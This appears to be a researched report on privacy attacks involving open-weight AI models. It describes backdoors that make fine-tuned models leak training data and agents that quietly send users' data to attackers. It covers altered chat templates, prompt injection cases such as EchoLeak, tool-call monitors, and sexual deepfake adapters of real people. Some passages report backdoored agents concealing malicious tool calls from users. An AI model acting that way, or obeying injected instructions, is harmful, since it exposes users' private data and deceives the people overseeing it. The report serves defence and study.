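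The researchers used a version of TRL, Hugging Face's free training software, that included queries in the loss by default. According to the current guide, Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the default depends on the data's format. If a company supplies separate prompts and completions, the software trains only on the completions. If it supplies chat messages, the software trains on the whole conversation unless the company changes a setting. An older edition, Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, already described the safer default for prompts and completions. Support logs are naturally chats, so a company that loads them unchanged with the default settings still trains on the queries and leaves them exposed.

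The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka describes leaving prompts out of the loss as the usual choice for this kind of fine-tuning, but it is not universal. In *MedGemma finetuning*, an undated exchange on Google's developer forum, a user asks why the example code for Google's open medical model trains on both prompts and answers. The reply is that the code follows the software's default.

### Defences that did not work, and one that cost too much

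A company might check a downloaded model for a backdoor by asking it for its training data and seeing whether it is suspiciously good at providing it. This worked when the secret instruction was in ordinary English. A differently worded request extracted 26.7% of the queries from the tampered Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 4.6% from the untampered version. When Zhang and colleagues tampered with the model using a meaningless string of letters as the instruction instead, the plain-English request extracted only 6.2%, while the string extracted 35.9%. A company that does not know the string is therefore unlikely to find the backdoor this way. Ordinary ability tests don't help either, since the tampered models did as well on them as the untampered ones.

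Leakage increased with longer fine-tuning, up to about the seventh or eighth pass through the data, because more passes meant more memorisation. Training an adapter instead of the full model reduced the score for Llama 3.1 8B from 81.5% to 72.0% and hardly changed it for Qwen2.5 7B. Rounding the weights afterwards had almost no effect. Adding 1,000 examples of safe refusals raised the share of extraction requests that the Llama model declined from 1.8% to 11.9%, but an attacker can repeat a declined request.

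The researchers argued, without running tests, that older defences against backdoors mostly do not fit this problem. Some look for odd triggers inside normal inputs, while others blend the suspect model with a clean one trained on the same data, which the company does not have.

Differential privacy stopped the data theft, but it also stopped most of the learning. The researchers fine-tuned a tampered Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems, using different values of the privacy parameter *ε*.

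| Training | Correct answers on a mathematics test | Best-of-ten match with training queries |
|---|---|---|
| Without differential privacy | 14.0% | 83.0% |
| *ε* = 100 | 4.6% | 4.2% |
| *ε* = 8 | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| *ε* = 4 | 1.2% | 3.0% |

This attack requires the model to memorise whole queries, and a model that has barely learned anything from the data cannot have memorised much of it. Feng and Tramèr's backdoor only had to reveal whether one record was present, so the apparent safety of even the very weak *ε* = 100 against this attack does not refute their warning.

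How much differential privacy degrades a model also varies with the task. In the Munich hospital experiment, it did little harm to the smallest model's follow-up plans. A company would have to measure the effect on its own tasks and, going by these mathematics runs, allow for about 1.5 times the memory and training time.

### Detecting a person's record

Sometimes an attacker already has a record and only wants to know whether a company trained a model on it. Finding out can itself be a privacy breach. If the company is an addiction clinic, for example, learning that it trained on a woman's record suggests that she was a patient.

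In *Privacy Backdoors* (a different paper from Feng and Tramèr's, which shares the title), Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024) made such detection much easier by training language models to memorise the target records before release. Fine-tuning then strengthened the model's memory of the targets that were in the company's data, while its memory of the others tended to fade. The table shows how many fine-tuning records the attack correctly identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the records not used in fine-tuning.

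| Records | Untampered model | Tampered model |
|---|---|---|
| Invented names and contact details | 24.2% | 96.3% |
| Entries from a public collection of personal data | 4.9% | 87.4% |
| Invented diagnoses added to hospital data | 2.4% | 93.3% |

These models were small, and in the tests on names and contact details each record appeared ten times in the fine-tuning data, which makes memorisation easier. The attacker also needs the probabilities behind the model's answers. When Wen and colleagues limited the output to the five most likely tokens, the 87.4% fell to 44.8%. Fine-tuning with an adapter reduced it to 32.6%, and training the adapter on a heavily rounded-off model reduced it to 4.9%. Detection also improved for records the attacker had not chosen in advance, if they resembled the chosen ones.

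In *Forget to Flourish*, Rashid, Liu and colleagues (2025) used unlearning, normally a way to remove data from a model, to make a model leak its fine-tuning data. The attacker made the model worse at predicting garbled versions of the target records, while limiting the damage to its general ability. The model then fitted the real versions too closely during fine-tuning, which made them easier to recognise and recover.

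To recover a record, the attacker had to know the first fifth of it. Out of 500 pieces of personal data, the attacker recovered 8 from a fine-tuned Llama 2 model without tampering and 32 with it. For GPT-Neo, a smaller model, the number rose from 42 to 103. Fine-tuning with adapters again offered some protection, and the attacker recovered only 5 pieces from the tampered Llama 2.

Repetition had the largest effect in these tests. Recoveries from the tampered Llama 2 rose from 32 when each personal record appeared once in the fine-tuning data to 107 when it appeared three times and 430 when it appeared 15 times. Rashid and colleagues note that such duplicates are common in real datasets.

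### Code that comes with the weights

Some models have designs that standard software cannot run, so their publishers supply code along with the weights. *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026; a different team from the one behind ReGap) describes an attack that tampers with this code but not the weights. During fine-tuning, the code looks for strings such as access keys and phone numbers and makes the model memorise them. The attacker later extracts these strings by querying the fine-tuned model, and each comes with a check code that shows whether it is genuine.

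With adapter training, the attack succeeded over 98% of the time, a higher rate than Zhang and colleagues achieved. That rate is for rare random strings, which their kind of attack handles badly. Training on answers alone would probably not stop the attack, because the hidden code adds its own training examples. Li and colleagues found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run supplied code.

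### Known incidents and checks before fine-tuning

Nobody appears to have publicly reported a real theft by any of these methods. The evidence comes from researchers who tampered with models themselves and then attacked their own fine-tuned versions. Their experiments are good evidence that the attacks work, at least on the models tested, but they don't measure how often anyone tries them. A victim might well not notice an attack, because the attacker can send messages through the same chat window as everyone else.

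Some training data contains personal information that attackers could steal. Li and colleagues cite South Korea's privacy regulator, which found in 2021 that the chatbot company ScatterLab had trained on private chats containing names, phone numbers and addresses. In 2024 the regulator found national identity and credit card numbers in the training data of six AI providers.

The attacker would also have to find the company's chatbot, but many companies name the model they started from. If a company doesn't, the attacker can still recognize the chatbot by training the model, before release, to respond to a second secret signal. This is a nonsense message that gets a fixed reply only from the attacker's model. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, fine-tuned versions of two tampered models gave that reply 99% and 81% of the time.

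A company that discovers the tampering can take its chatbot offline and start again from a clean model. This stops further theft through the chatbot, but the company cannot recover the stolen records or any copies of the weights it has published. Most of the useful protection therefore has to be in place before training.

The simplest check is to verify where the model came from. Wen and colleagues recommend that developers publish checksums, short codes calculated from a file that change if anyone alters it. A company can compare checksums to tell whether a re-uploaded model is identical to the original. This doesn't help if the original developer tampered with the model, although a large developer has more to lose from being caught than an anonymous uploader. Derivative models, such as the stripped versions on Hugging Face, are harder to check because their weights are supposed to differ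 from the original's.

Hugging Face's training software does not run code supplied with a model unless the user allows it. A company can keep that default by choosing a model that standard software supports. Reading the code before running it is a weaker safeguard, because the attack by Li and colleagues evaded the code audits they tried.

The company should also compute the training loss only on the answers, regardless of the default setting, and make no more passes through the data than the task needs. Once the model is online, withholding token probabilities makes it harder to tell whether a particular record was in the fine-tuning data. Limiting the number of requests per account would slow down anyone trying to collect 100,000 answers, though a patient attacker could spread the requests over many accounts.

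Keeping personal data out of the training file is more dependable than any of these measures. Removing duplicates is easy and, judging by the results of Rashid and colleagues, well worth doing. Masking personal details, as with the hospital letters, takes more work, but a tampered model cannot reveal the masked details because it was never trained on them.

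## AI agents made to send out their users' data

The tampered models described so far could leak only the records a company had trained them on. An agent can reach much more through its tools, including a store of everything its user has told it. An altered agent can look up this data and send it to a stranger without anyone else having to act, whereas an altered ordinary chatbot may give a false or harmful answer, but a person still has to read it and act on it.

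A model uses a tool by writing a short request, or tool call, that names the tool and the task, such as searching the user's email for invoices. Ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's working text. The model then writes another call or its final reply, which is often all the user reads. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) describes how users may check each call at first but switch to automatic approval once the agent has worked well for a while.

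An agent can leak data this way only if it has one tool that reads private information and another that contacts the outside world. Many agents have both. Even a web search counts as outside contact, because it sends text to someone else's computer, and that text can include a name or a phone number.

The office-assistant experiment showed that harmless training can make an agent overshare by accident, but in the cases below an attacker has arranged to receive the data. The attacker either alters the model before people download it or plants misleading text where the agent will read it. If the agent is a hosted service, its host can fix the fault for all users, but nobody can fix every downloaded copy.

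### Back-Reveal

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) studied an attack they call Back-Reveal. The attacker fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession or hobby. People download it and run it on their own machines, connected to a memory of past conversations and a web search tool. The assistant normally behaves well, but under conditions the attacker chose, it also looks up what it has stored about the user and sends this to the attacker's server, which is disguised as a search service.

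The tests used three open-weight models with 7 billion to 20 billion weights, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Each model served as an assistant for livestreamers, caregivers of people with Alzheimer's disease, or students of AI. The user details were invented, and the tools ran in a closed test environment.

The attack counted as successful if the agent read its memory and then contacted the attacker's server. This happened on 94.3% to 98.8% of requests that met the attacker's conditions, depending on the model and audience, and on 0.1% to 1.2% of ordinary requests. The altered models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%, so a user comparing scores would have no reason to suspect them.

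The attacker's server can also reply to the agent in a way that steers the conversation towards details it still lacks. Zhang and Pei estimated how much of a ten-item personal profile this could collect. The hidden behaviour started 97.0% of the time, and the server's replies got past the stricter of two security filters 81.2% of the time. The chance that both happen in one turn of the conversation is

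0.970 × 0.812 ≈ 0.788.

At two new details per successful turn, five turns would yield 5 × 2 × 0.788 ≈ 7.9 details, close to the researchers' estimate of 7.8. They call this an upper bound because it assumes a user who keeps answering. Their estimate falls to 2.6 if there is only an even chance at each turn that the conversation continues in the attacker's favour, and their formula for less cooperative users gives lower values still. These figures are calculated, not measured in conversations with real users.

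The two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, did little to stop the theft itself. In the default settings that Zhang and Pei used, they look for suspicious instructions in search results but don't inspect what the agent sends out, which is where the stolen data is.

OpenAI cannot repair an altered copy of gpt-oss-20b, so each user would have to find out about the problem and delete the model.

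### Altered chat templates

An attacker can get a similar result without changing any weights. An open-weight model comes with a chat template, a small program that runs every time someone uses the model and marks who is speaking in the conversation. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) altered templates to add the attacker's instructions to the model's input when chosen conditions were met. The model treated these instructions as coming from whoever had set it up and gave them priority over the user's.

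Fogel and colleagues first tested this on 18 models from seven families, using instructions to answer factual questions wrongly. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the conditions were met and hardly changed otherwise. The attacker needs only a modified file to upload, not training data or expensive hardware.

The researchers then gave an altered model to Browser Use, a free program that lets a model operate a web browser, and asked it to buy two items from a mock shop. In all four trials that met the attacker's conditions, the agent sent the customer's name, email address, postal address and full card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as usual. In three trials that did not meet the conditions, it sent nothing. With only four trials, the true success rate could be as low as about 50%.

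Larger tests gave more varied results. On AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks, the altered templates made two models carry out the attacker's task 61% and 69% of the time. A third, Qwen3-8B, did so only 19% of the time. In most of the cases where the attack on Qwen3-8B failed, the model either concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while still reasoning, so Fogel and colleagues don't credit the lower rate to better safety training. A defence that marks outside material as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the attacker's instructions came from the template.

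An altered template can also harm people who have never used the model. In another demonstration, a coding agent built a web application and added code that sent login credentials to the attacker when someone opened the application. The agent did not mention this code in its summary of the work.

Most people who run open-weight models on home computers depend on repackaged files. Developers usually publish weights at full precision, and volunteers turn them into smaller files that bundle the rounded-off weights with a template. According to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million files in the most common of these formats in April 2026. The researchers uploaded several altered models to the site, and its security scans raised no warning. They later removed the models and reported the problem to Hugging Face and to LM Studio, a program for running models at home. Neither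 had committed to a fix by the time the researchers published.

However, templates are much easier to check than weights. A user can compare the template in a downloaded file with the one on the original developer's page and, if they differ, replace it without changing the weights. Some differences are legitimate, because companies often add their own instructions, so a mismatch does not prove that a template is harmful. Those 1.8 million files contained only 3,130 distinct templates, so a site the size of Hugging Face could probably review every one. The researchers also suggest scanning automatically for suspicious patterns. This would have caught both altered files in their evaluation, but they expect that a careful attacker could evade it.

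### Detecting an altered agent

Altered weights are harder to check because nobody can read the hidden behaviour in them. To test ways of detecting such models, Pallakonda and colleagues trained two small Qwen models to add a tool call that uploaded the user's credentials whenever a condition they chose was met. The models made the call on at least 99.6% of requests that met the condition and almost never on others. Their replies to the user did not mention the upload, whereas an unaltered model shown the same call in its working text mentioned it in more than 90% of its replies. Asking an agent what it has done therefore cannot replace checking its tool calls.

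The researchers compared four methods of detection.

| Method | What the defender needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Check each tool call before it runs | The agent's tool calls | Caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones |
| Run the model with its randomness turned up | The weights and a way to recognise a malicious call | Malicious calls on 2.1% to 4.1% of ordinary requests, and none from clean models |
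| Compare its weights with those of a clean twin | The original model and the suspect's training recipe | Weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far as the twin's |
| Give it standard safety and truthfulness tests | The tests and a clean twin | Did not distinguish altered models from clean ones |

The first method works in two stages. A small, fast model sorts every call into safe, doubtful or critical. Critical calls go to a larger model, which reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies the call. The small model alone caught all the malicious calls but also flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones, too many for daily use. The second stage cut this to 1.73% and added about half a second per call on average. Using OpenAI's hosted GPT-5-nano for the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.67%, but took about two seconds per call and would require sending parts of private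 conversations to another company.

Even a false alarm rate of 1.73% could lead users to start approving everything again. If one call in 10,000 were malicious, a user would face about 173 false alarms for each real one. The perfect detection rate may not hold for other kinds of theft, because all the malicious calls in the test were the same command placed in different conversations. The monitor recognised this command reliably without having seen it in training, but other attacks could be harder to recognise than an upload of credentials. Back-Reveal, for example, sends data out in what looks like a web search.

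The second method runs the model at a high temperature, a setting that makes it pick less likely words more often. At high temperatures, the altered models sometimes made the malicious call even when its condition was not met, so a tester did not have to know the condition. The clean models never made the call in 12,000 attempts. However, the researchers recognised the call because they had written it themselves. A user who doesn't know what to look for would need the first method's monitor to recognise it, and Pallakonda and colleagues have not tried that combination on other malicious calls.

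Comparing weights is realistic only for sites like Hugging Face or specialist safety teams, because it requires training a clean model in the same way as the suspect one. The publisher can misstate how it trained the model and is unlikely to hand over its training data. The standard tests failed because these models, like the backdoored models described earlier, behaved normally unless the condition was met.

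All these results come from one family of models, with 4 billion and 8 billion weights, and a single condition. Users of local agents still have a practical advantage. The malicious behaviour may be invisible in the weights, but the agent must make a tool call to steal data, and whoever runs it can inspect that call before it takes effect.

### EchoLeak and prompt injection

A hosted assistant that nobody has altered can still send out private data. Language models receive their instructions and the material they work on as one stretch of text, and they can't reliably tell the two apart. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing instructions in the model's input that override what its developer or user wants. The injection is indirect if the attacker puts the instructions in something the model will read later, such as an email or a web page.

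The best-documented example is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that an outsider only had to send an employee an email that looked like normal business correspondence. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email, collect sensitive information from other messages and files, and send it to the attacker's server. The employee did not have to click on anything or even open the email. The attack could expose any data the employee's account could reach, which might include information about colleagues and customers.

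An earlier Copilot flaw worked only if the user clicked a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes how an email could make Copilot gather data from the inbox and place it in that link. Researchers reported the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July.

Aim Security found EchoLeak in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, writes that Microsoft attempted a fix in April but found further problems in May. Microsoft finished the repair that month, and both companies disclosed the flaw on 11 June. Adir Gruss, a co-founder of Aim, considered five months very slow for such a repair and attributed the delay partly to Microsoft's teams being new to this kind of flaw.

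Microsoft said that the flaw had affected no customers. It has an interest in saying so, but as the host it is also best placed to look for signs of an attack. Three days after the disclosure, the US cybersecurity agency also recorded no exploitation (GCVE, 2025). Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind. It was real-world in that it worked against a product in daily use, but the only people known to have used it were the researchers who found it.

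Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so every customer received the fix without installing anything. Aim could also wait until the flaw was fixed before publishing the details. Someone who discovers an altered open-weight agent cannot wait for a fix that reaches every user, and a public warning reaches only the users who see it.

### The limits of central repair

A host can close one path of attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Gruss blames a design in which agents handle trusted and untrusted text together. He thinks a lasting fix requires either models that better separate the two or mandatory controls in the surrounding software. Microsoft has since had to repair Copilot again. Its *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, concerns another flaw through which an outsider could make Copilot disclose information.

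Fixing a flaw centrally also depends on the host acting promptly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw that affected ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when users connected it to Gmail. Researchers reported it in June 2025 and OpenAI fixed it in early August, with no sign of a campaign against real users. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that a researcher at the security company Adversa got xAI's assistant Grok to send out users' chats and personal information. xAI learned of the flaw in June 2026, but the attack still worked when the story appeared on 20 August. Users could do little to protect themselves except avoid giving Grok outside material to read.

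ShadowLeak shows a further disadvantage of hosted agents. The stolen data went out from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so a company monitoring its own network could have missed it. A company that runs an agent itself can at least see every call the agent makes.

Prompt injection also works against open-weight agents. People who run these agents don't get Microsoft's filters or fixes, so they have to add protections to the surrounding software themselves. Prompt injection differs from an altered model in who planted the instructions, but users of local agents have to make the repairs in both cases.

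### Known thefts in 2026

No confirmed theft of personal data by either route seems to have become public in 2026, although one could easily have gone unreported or unnoticed. Hosts of assistants can search their records for past attacks once they know of a flaw, but people who run a downloaded agent may keep no such records. The lack of reported cases is therefore weaker evidence that no theft occurred for altered models than it is for hosted assistants.

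Two real incidents resemble this kind of attack. In one, the head of Spain's data protection agency announced on 14 September what the agency called the country's first personal data breach carried out with an AI agent. *AI Agent Carries Out Multi-Stage Data Theft Attack* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the agent logged in to a system, found weaknesses in an application, changed personal data and gained access to invoices. The breach exposed real people's data, but the intruder apparently used their own agent rather than turning a victim's assistant against its user. The agency had not yet investigated the case in detail.

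*Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn* (Cabral, 2026) reports Binance's account of the other incident, in which attackers stole cryptocurrency from the exchange with the help of one of its internal AI tools. The case is not evidence of personal data theft.

The remaining evidence shows demonstrations and preparation for attacks, not actual thefts. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, writes that criminals are developing tools for indirect prompt injection against agents. Their interest makes real thefts more likely.

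### What users can do

The surest protection is to limit the data an agent can access. An assistant that summarises news does not need access to a mailbox, and a shopping agent can fill a basket and leave the customer to enter the card number. If the agent in the mock shop had worked this way, it would have had no card details to send. Users of hosted assistants can disconnect email and file storage when they don't need them, which also protects that data while the users wait for the host to repair a flaw.

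An agent that needs private data often doesn't need unrestricted access to the internet. Zhang and Pei recommend letting it contact only approved addresses and limiting how much it can send. They also suggest separating the tools that read private memory from those that contact outside services, so that an agent needs special permission to use both in one task. They did not test these measures, and some tasks need both kinds of tool. Booking a flight, for example, means sending the passenger's name to an airline. A list of approved addresses can also fail, as it did when EchoLeak used an approved service to get past Microsoft's restrictions on where Copilot's answers could load content from. Each address on the list should therefore belong to a service that won't pass data on to others.

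Reddy and Gujral advise guarding against prompt injection by keeping text from outsiders apart from internal documents. For example, a company could stop its assistant from using emails from external senders when it answers questions about internal files, though the assistant would then miss some relevant messages. Reddy and Gujral also recommend filtering the model's inputs and outputs, but EchoLeak evaded both kinds of filter in Copilot.

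Monitoring should cover tool calls, because an altered agent's reply may not mention the call that sent out the user's data. Pallakonda and colleagues are releasing their monitor as free software. Since people tire of approving every call, it makes sense to ask for approval only when something unusual happens, such as an agent contacting a new address right after reading private data. A log of calls would also let a user find out later what an agent had sent and whom to warn.

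Finally, users should download models from the original developer's page where possible, and check that the file and its template match what the developer published. This is difficult for the smaller repackaged versions, which often come from volunteers. A user with the necessary skill and equipment can make the smaller version from the official weights instead. Otherwise, a well-known repackager is probably safer than an anonymous one, but neither download counts nor benchmark scores would have exposed any of the altered models described above.

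## Image models adapted to depict real people without consent

An altered image model can harm someone who has never used AI, whereas an altered agent puts its own users' data at risk. To make an image model depict a particular person, whoever alters it needs only photographs of that person. Most of the people depicted are women, and many of the altered models are meant for making sexual pictures.

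### How a model learns a face

The best-known open image models belong to the Stable Diffusion family, first released in 2022. During training, software adds random noise to captioned pictures and the model learns to remove it. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step until the result fits the user's description. Such a model can generate faces, but it usually can't depict a particular private individual, because its training data included few or no pictures labelled with their name.

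The weights of an adapter trained on pictures of one person come to represent that person's appearance. Anyone who loads the adapter alongside the original model can then generate images of the person in any scene the model can draw. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found that some of the most popular adapters were trained on around 200 pictures of a person, but many uploaders said they had needed as few as 20.

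The original developer's filters usually don't stop people from making images of someone without consent, because anyone running the model at home can leave the filters out. A developer can also keep sexual images out of the training data, which does affect the weights. The makers of Wan, an open video model, say they did this. But other people can still fine-tune Wan to produce sexual content, as *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) points out.

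### 34,439 models

Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute counted the adapted models that anyone could download. By the end of 2024, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models, and 80% of these were adapters. People had downloaded the tagged models 14,908,183 times since November 2022, or about 430 times per model. Download counts don't measure how many people used the models or how many pictures those people made, since one adapter can produce any number of pictures.

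The researchers also labelled 15,349 versions of Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open model family, by hand. These came from both Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from names and descriptions that 2,081 were meant to depict an identifiable person, and 96.4% of those depicted women. (The paper gives the total as 2,083 in one place, but its own rows add up to 2,081. The percentage is the same either way.)

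The word "celebrity" covered a wide range of people. Uploaders had tagged 1,165 of the Civitai models with "Instagram" or "Insta", and one woman depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers there. It is harder to tell how many of the models were meant for sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual depictions of real people, which gave uploaders a reason to be vague. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not run any of the models. During the study, Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind, which makes closed image models, but the counts come from data that the two sites make available.

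Cui and colleagues studied finished pictures and videos instead. They collected 24,105 sexual fakes from a board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, over 41 days in early 2026. They estimate that 55.8% depicted people who were not celebrities, compared with 4.7% in earlier studies. Some of this difference arises because the earlier research included a site that allowed only celebrities. The software that sorted celebrities from other people was also only 88% accurate in a check of 100 images. But *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) supports the broad finding. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from the same board, posters often described the targets as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

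Most of these private individuals probably had no adapter trained on them. Newer tools can alter a single photograph or turn it into a short video without training on the person. Almost all the person-specific sexual adapters that Cui and colleagues found through 4chan were of famous women, whose photographs are plentiful. However, a count of public models would not include an adapter that someone trained on a former partner and never shared.

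### Why this is a privacy breach

In the GPT-3.5 Turbo case, researchers recovered personal data that the developer had put into the model. With adapted image models, someone else adds the personal data after release, and the original model may have contained nothing about the person. Using the photographs this way breaches contextual privacy. For example, a woman who posts holiday pictures for her friends has not agreed to let a stranger train a sexual image generator on them.

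A fabricated picture of a woman can violate her privacy even though it does not show her real body, because it uses her face without her consent. The harm may also resemble defamation, since the picture reveals no true fact about her and viewers may be unable to tell which parts are invented. Labeling the picture "fake" would prevent that deception, but it would not give her back control over the use of her face. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also note that such images often circulate with identifying information, and that victims suffer harassment and stalking.

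The developer cannot fix this by cleaning its training data, because the photographs were never in it. The woman can delete her pictures from the web, but that does not change an adapter someone has already trained on them. A later section covers whether the adapter itself counts as personal data under European law.

### Transformer's investigation of Hugging Face

In June 2026 the news site Transformer reported that a single Hugging Face user was offering more than a dozen adapters for making fake nudes of people in and around politics. The targets included sitting members of Congress from both parties and one of America's top judges, according to *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*. The filenames showed that the uploader intended the adapters for use with a model known mainly for pornography. Anyone could download the adapters without an age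 check.

Hugging Face's content policy forbids sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people it shows. Transformer sent the company a list of links and had received no reply when it published. It had already confronted the company about similar tools in its 2025 article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. Hugging Face removed some of those tools, but most of the uploaders still appeared to have accounts a year later. Stokel-Walker described similarly uneven removals of language models without refusals.

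In July, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) added to the evidence against the platform. It examined Spaces, tools that users build and Hugging Face runs, which visitors can use in a web browser. Seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces undressed a clothed woman in a photograph on a simple request, and only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces showed any sign of checking their output. AI Forensics also set up its own Spaces, without advertising them as sexual, and monitored the requests. Of all requests, 73% were sexual and about 61% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Of the sexual requests, 6.7% targeted a minor. Visitors to a few experimental Spaces may not be typical of the site's users, but the requests came from real users rather than testers.

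The findings drew an official response within two days. Loupia (2026) reports in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred them to the European Commission and two French authorities. In the United States, Senator Maggie Hassan sent Hugging Face a list of questions, which the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published. Her letter cites reports that the company had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools and was working on it. Hugging Face had also reportedly said it was not technically possible to filter requests or scan results across the whole platform.

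### The withdrawal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its developer took down, was trained using LAION's huge index of online pictures, in which Stanford University researchers found links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the Stanford team called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. LAION cleaned its index, and the Stanford researcher David Thiel said the next step was to withdraw the models trained on the old version.

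At the end of August 2024, the company Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page. A few days earlier, David Evan Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, had asked Runway why it was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models that nobody was actively maintaining. The company did not call the removal a recall or ask people to delete their copies.

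Copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained on Hugging Face after Runway took its own page down. Hugging Face lists 2.36 million downloads for a community page for the model, last updated on 7 September 2024. On another page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, the uploader explains that the file is an archive made because Runway had removed its page. When Hawkins and colleagues wrote their study, the model still had more than 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face. Many of these may have been for harmless uses, but the withdrawal evidently did not make the model hard to get.

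Runway could delete only its own page, but Hugging Face could have deleted the copies it hosted, which would at least have made the model harder to find. The case is therefore a weak test of what a developer and a hosting site could achieve together.

### Civitai's ban

Civitai used to allow models of real people as long as the example pictures on the site were not sexual. Hawkins and colleagues called this a loophole because the rule did not restrict what people made with a model after downloading it. In spring 2025, under pressure from payment companies, Civitai stopped people from earning money with such content and made it harder to find (404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*). In May it banned models of real people altogether. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai also cited new laws in the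 United States and Europe.

Before Civitai deleted the models, users organised to save them. They moved more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hawkins and colleagues had found only 197 there at the end of 2024, but they left out little-used models and searched for only two model families, so the true increase is uncertain.

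Sharing also increased elsewhere. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) describes a brief spike in mentions of such tools on 4chan in July and August 2025, and suggests that the ban may have displaced the activity. Cui and colleagues later collected links to 1,451 openly sexual models from 4chan posts and from guides linked in those posts. Almost all led to one archive, which the researchers do not name. Of the models shared through that archive, 63% had disappeared from their original site at least once, but people could still download them.

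The ban may still have reduced casual use, because people now have to know where to look. Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford count since, so there is no good measure of how the total supply has changed. Civitai's enforcement also has gaps. Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn* relays a report that requests for fakes of real people, and the responses to them, remained on the site after the ban.

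The evidence is better that a platform can keep models off its own pages when it tries. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on Civitai for photorealistic depictions of minors, which the site already banned. Civitai reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. Account bans can also help because uploading is concentrated. One account uploaded 975 of the "Celebrity" models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders shared only one each. Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning repeat offenders and asking uploaders for evidence of consent.

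### What the Take It Down Act requires

The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate picture of an identifiable person without consent. It also covers "digital forgeries" that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the person depicted is an adult, the prosecution must also show that the publication caused harm or that the publisher intended harm, and the law exempts matters of public concern. The maximum prison sentence is two years, or three if the victim is a minor. Threatening to publish such a picture is also a crime.

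The second part of the law applies to websites and apps that mainly carry their users' content, and to those that regularly publish such images. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to give victims a way to request removal. They must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty (FTC, 2026). Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) lists the civil penalty as $53,088 per violation.

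The law covers pictures and does not mention models or adapters. If an uploader illustrates an adapter with a fake nude, the woman shown can probably have that picture removed, but nothing in the text requires the site to remove the adapter. Making a fake and keeping it private is not an offence under this law. Transformer noted in June 2026 that neither the United States nor the UK had yet explicitly banned distributing tools for making such fakes, although a UK law to do so was awaiting implementation.

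Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro looked for an early effect on the sharing of sexual fakes. They studied three websites from November 2024 to September 2025. During that period, the bill passed the House of Representatives on 28 April, and MrDeepfakes, a large site for such material, closed a week later. For each site, they combined activity on its other pornographic boards to estimate how the deepfake board would have developed without these events. 4chan's board for requests received an average of 3,294 more posts a week than estimated. The increases over the estimates were 737 posts a week in another site's section for fakes and 103 in the third site's section for AI-generated content.

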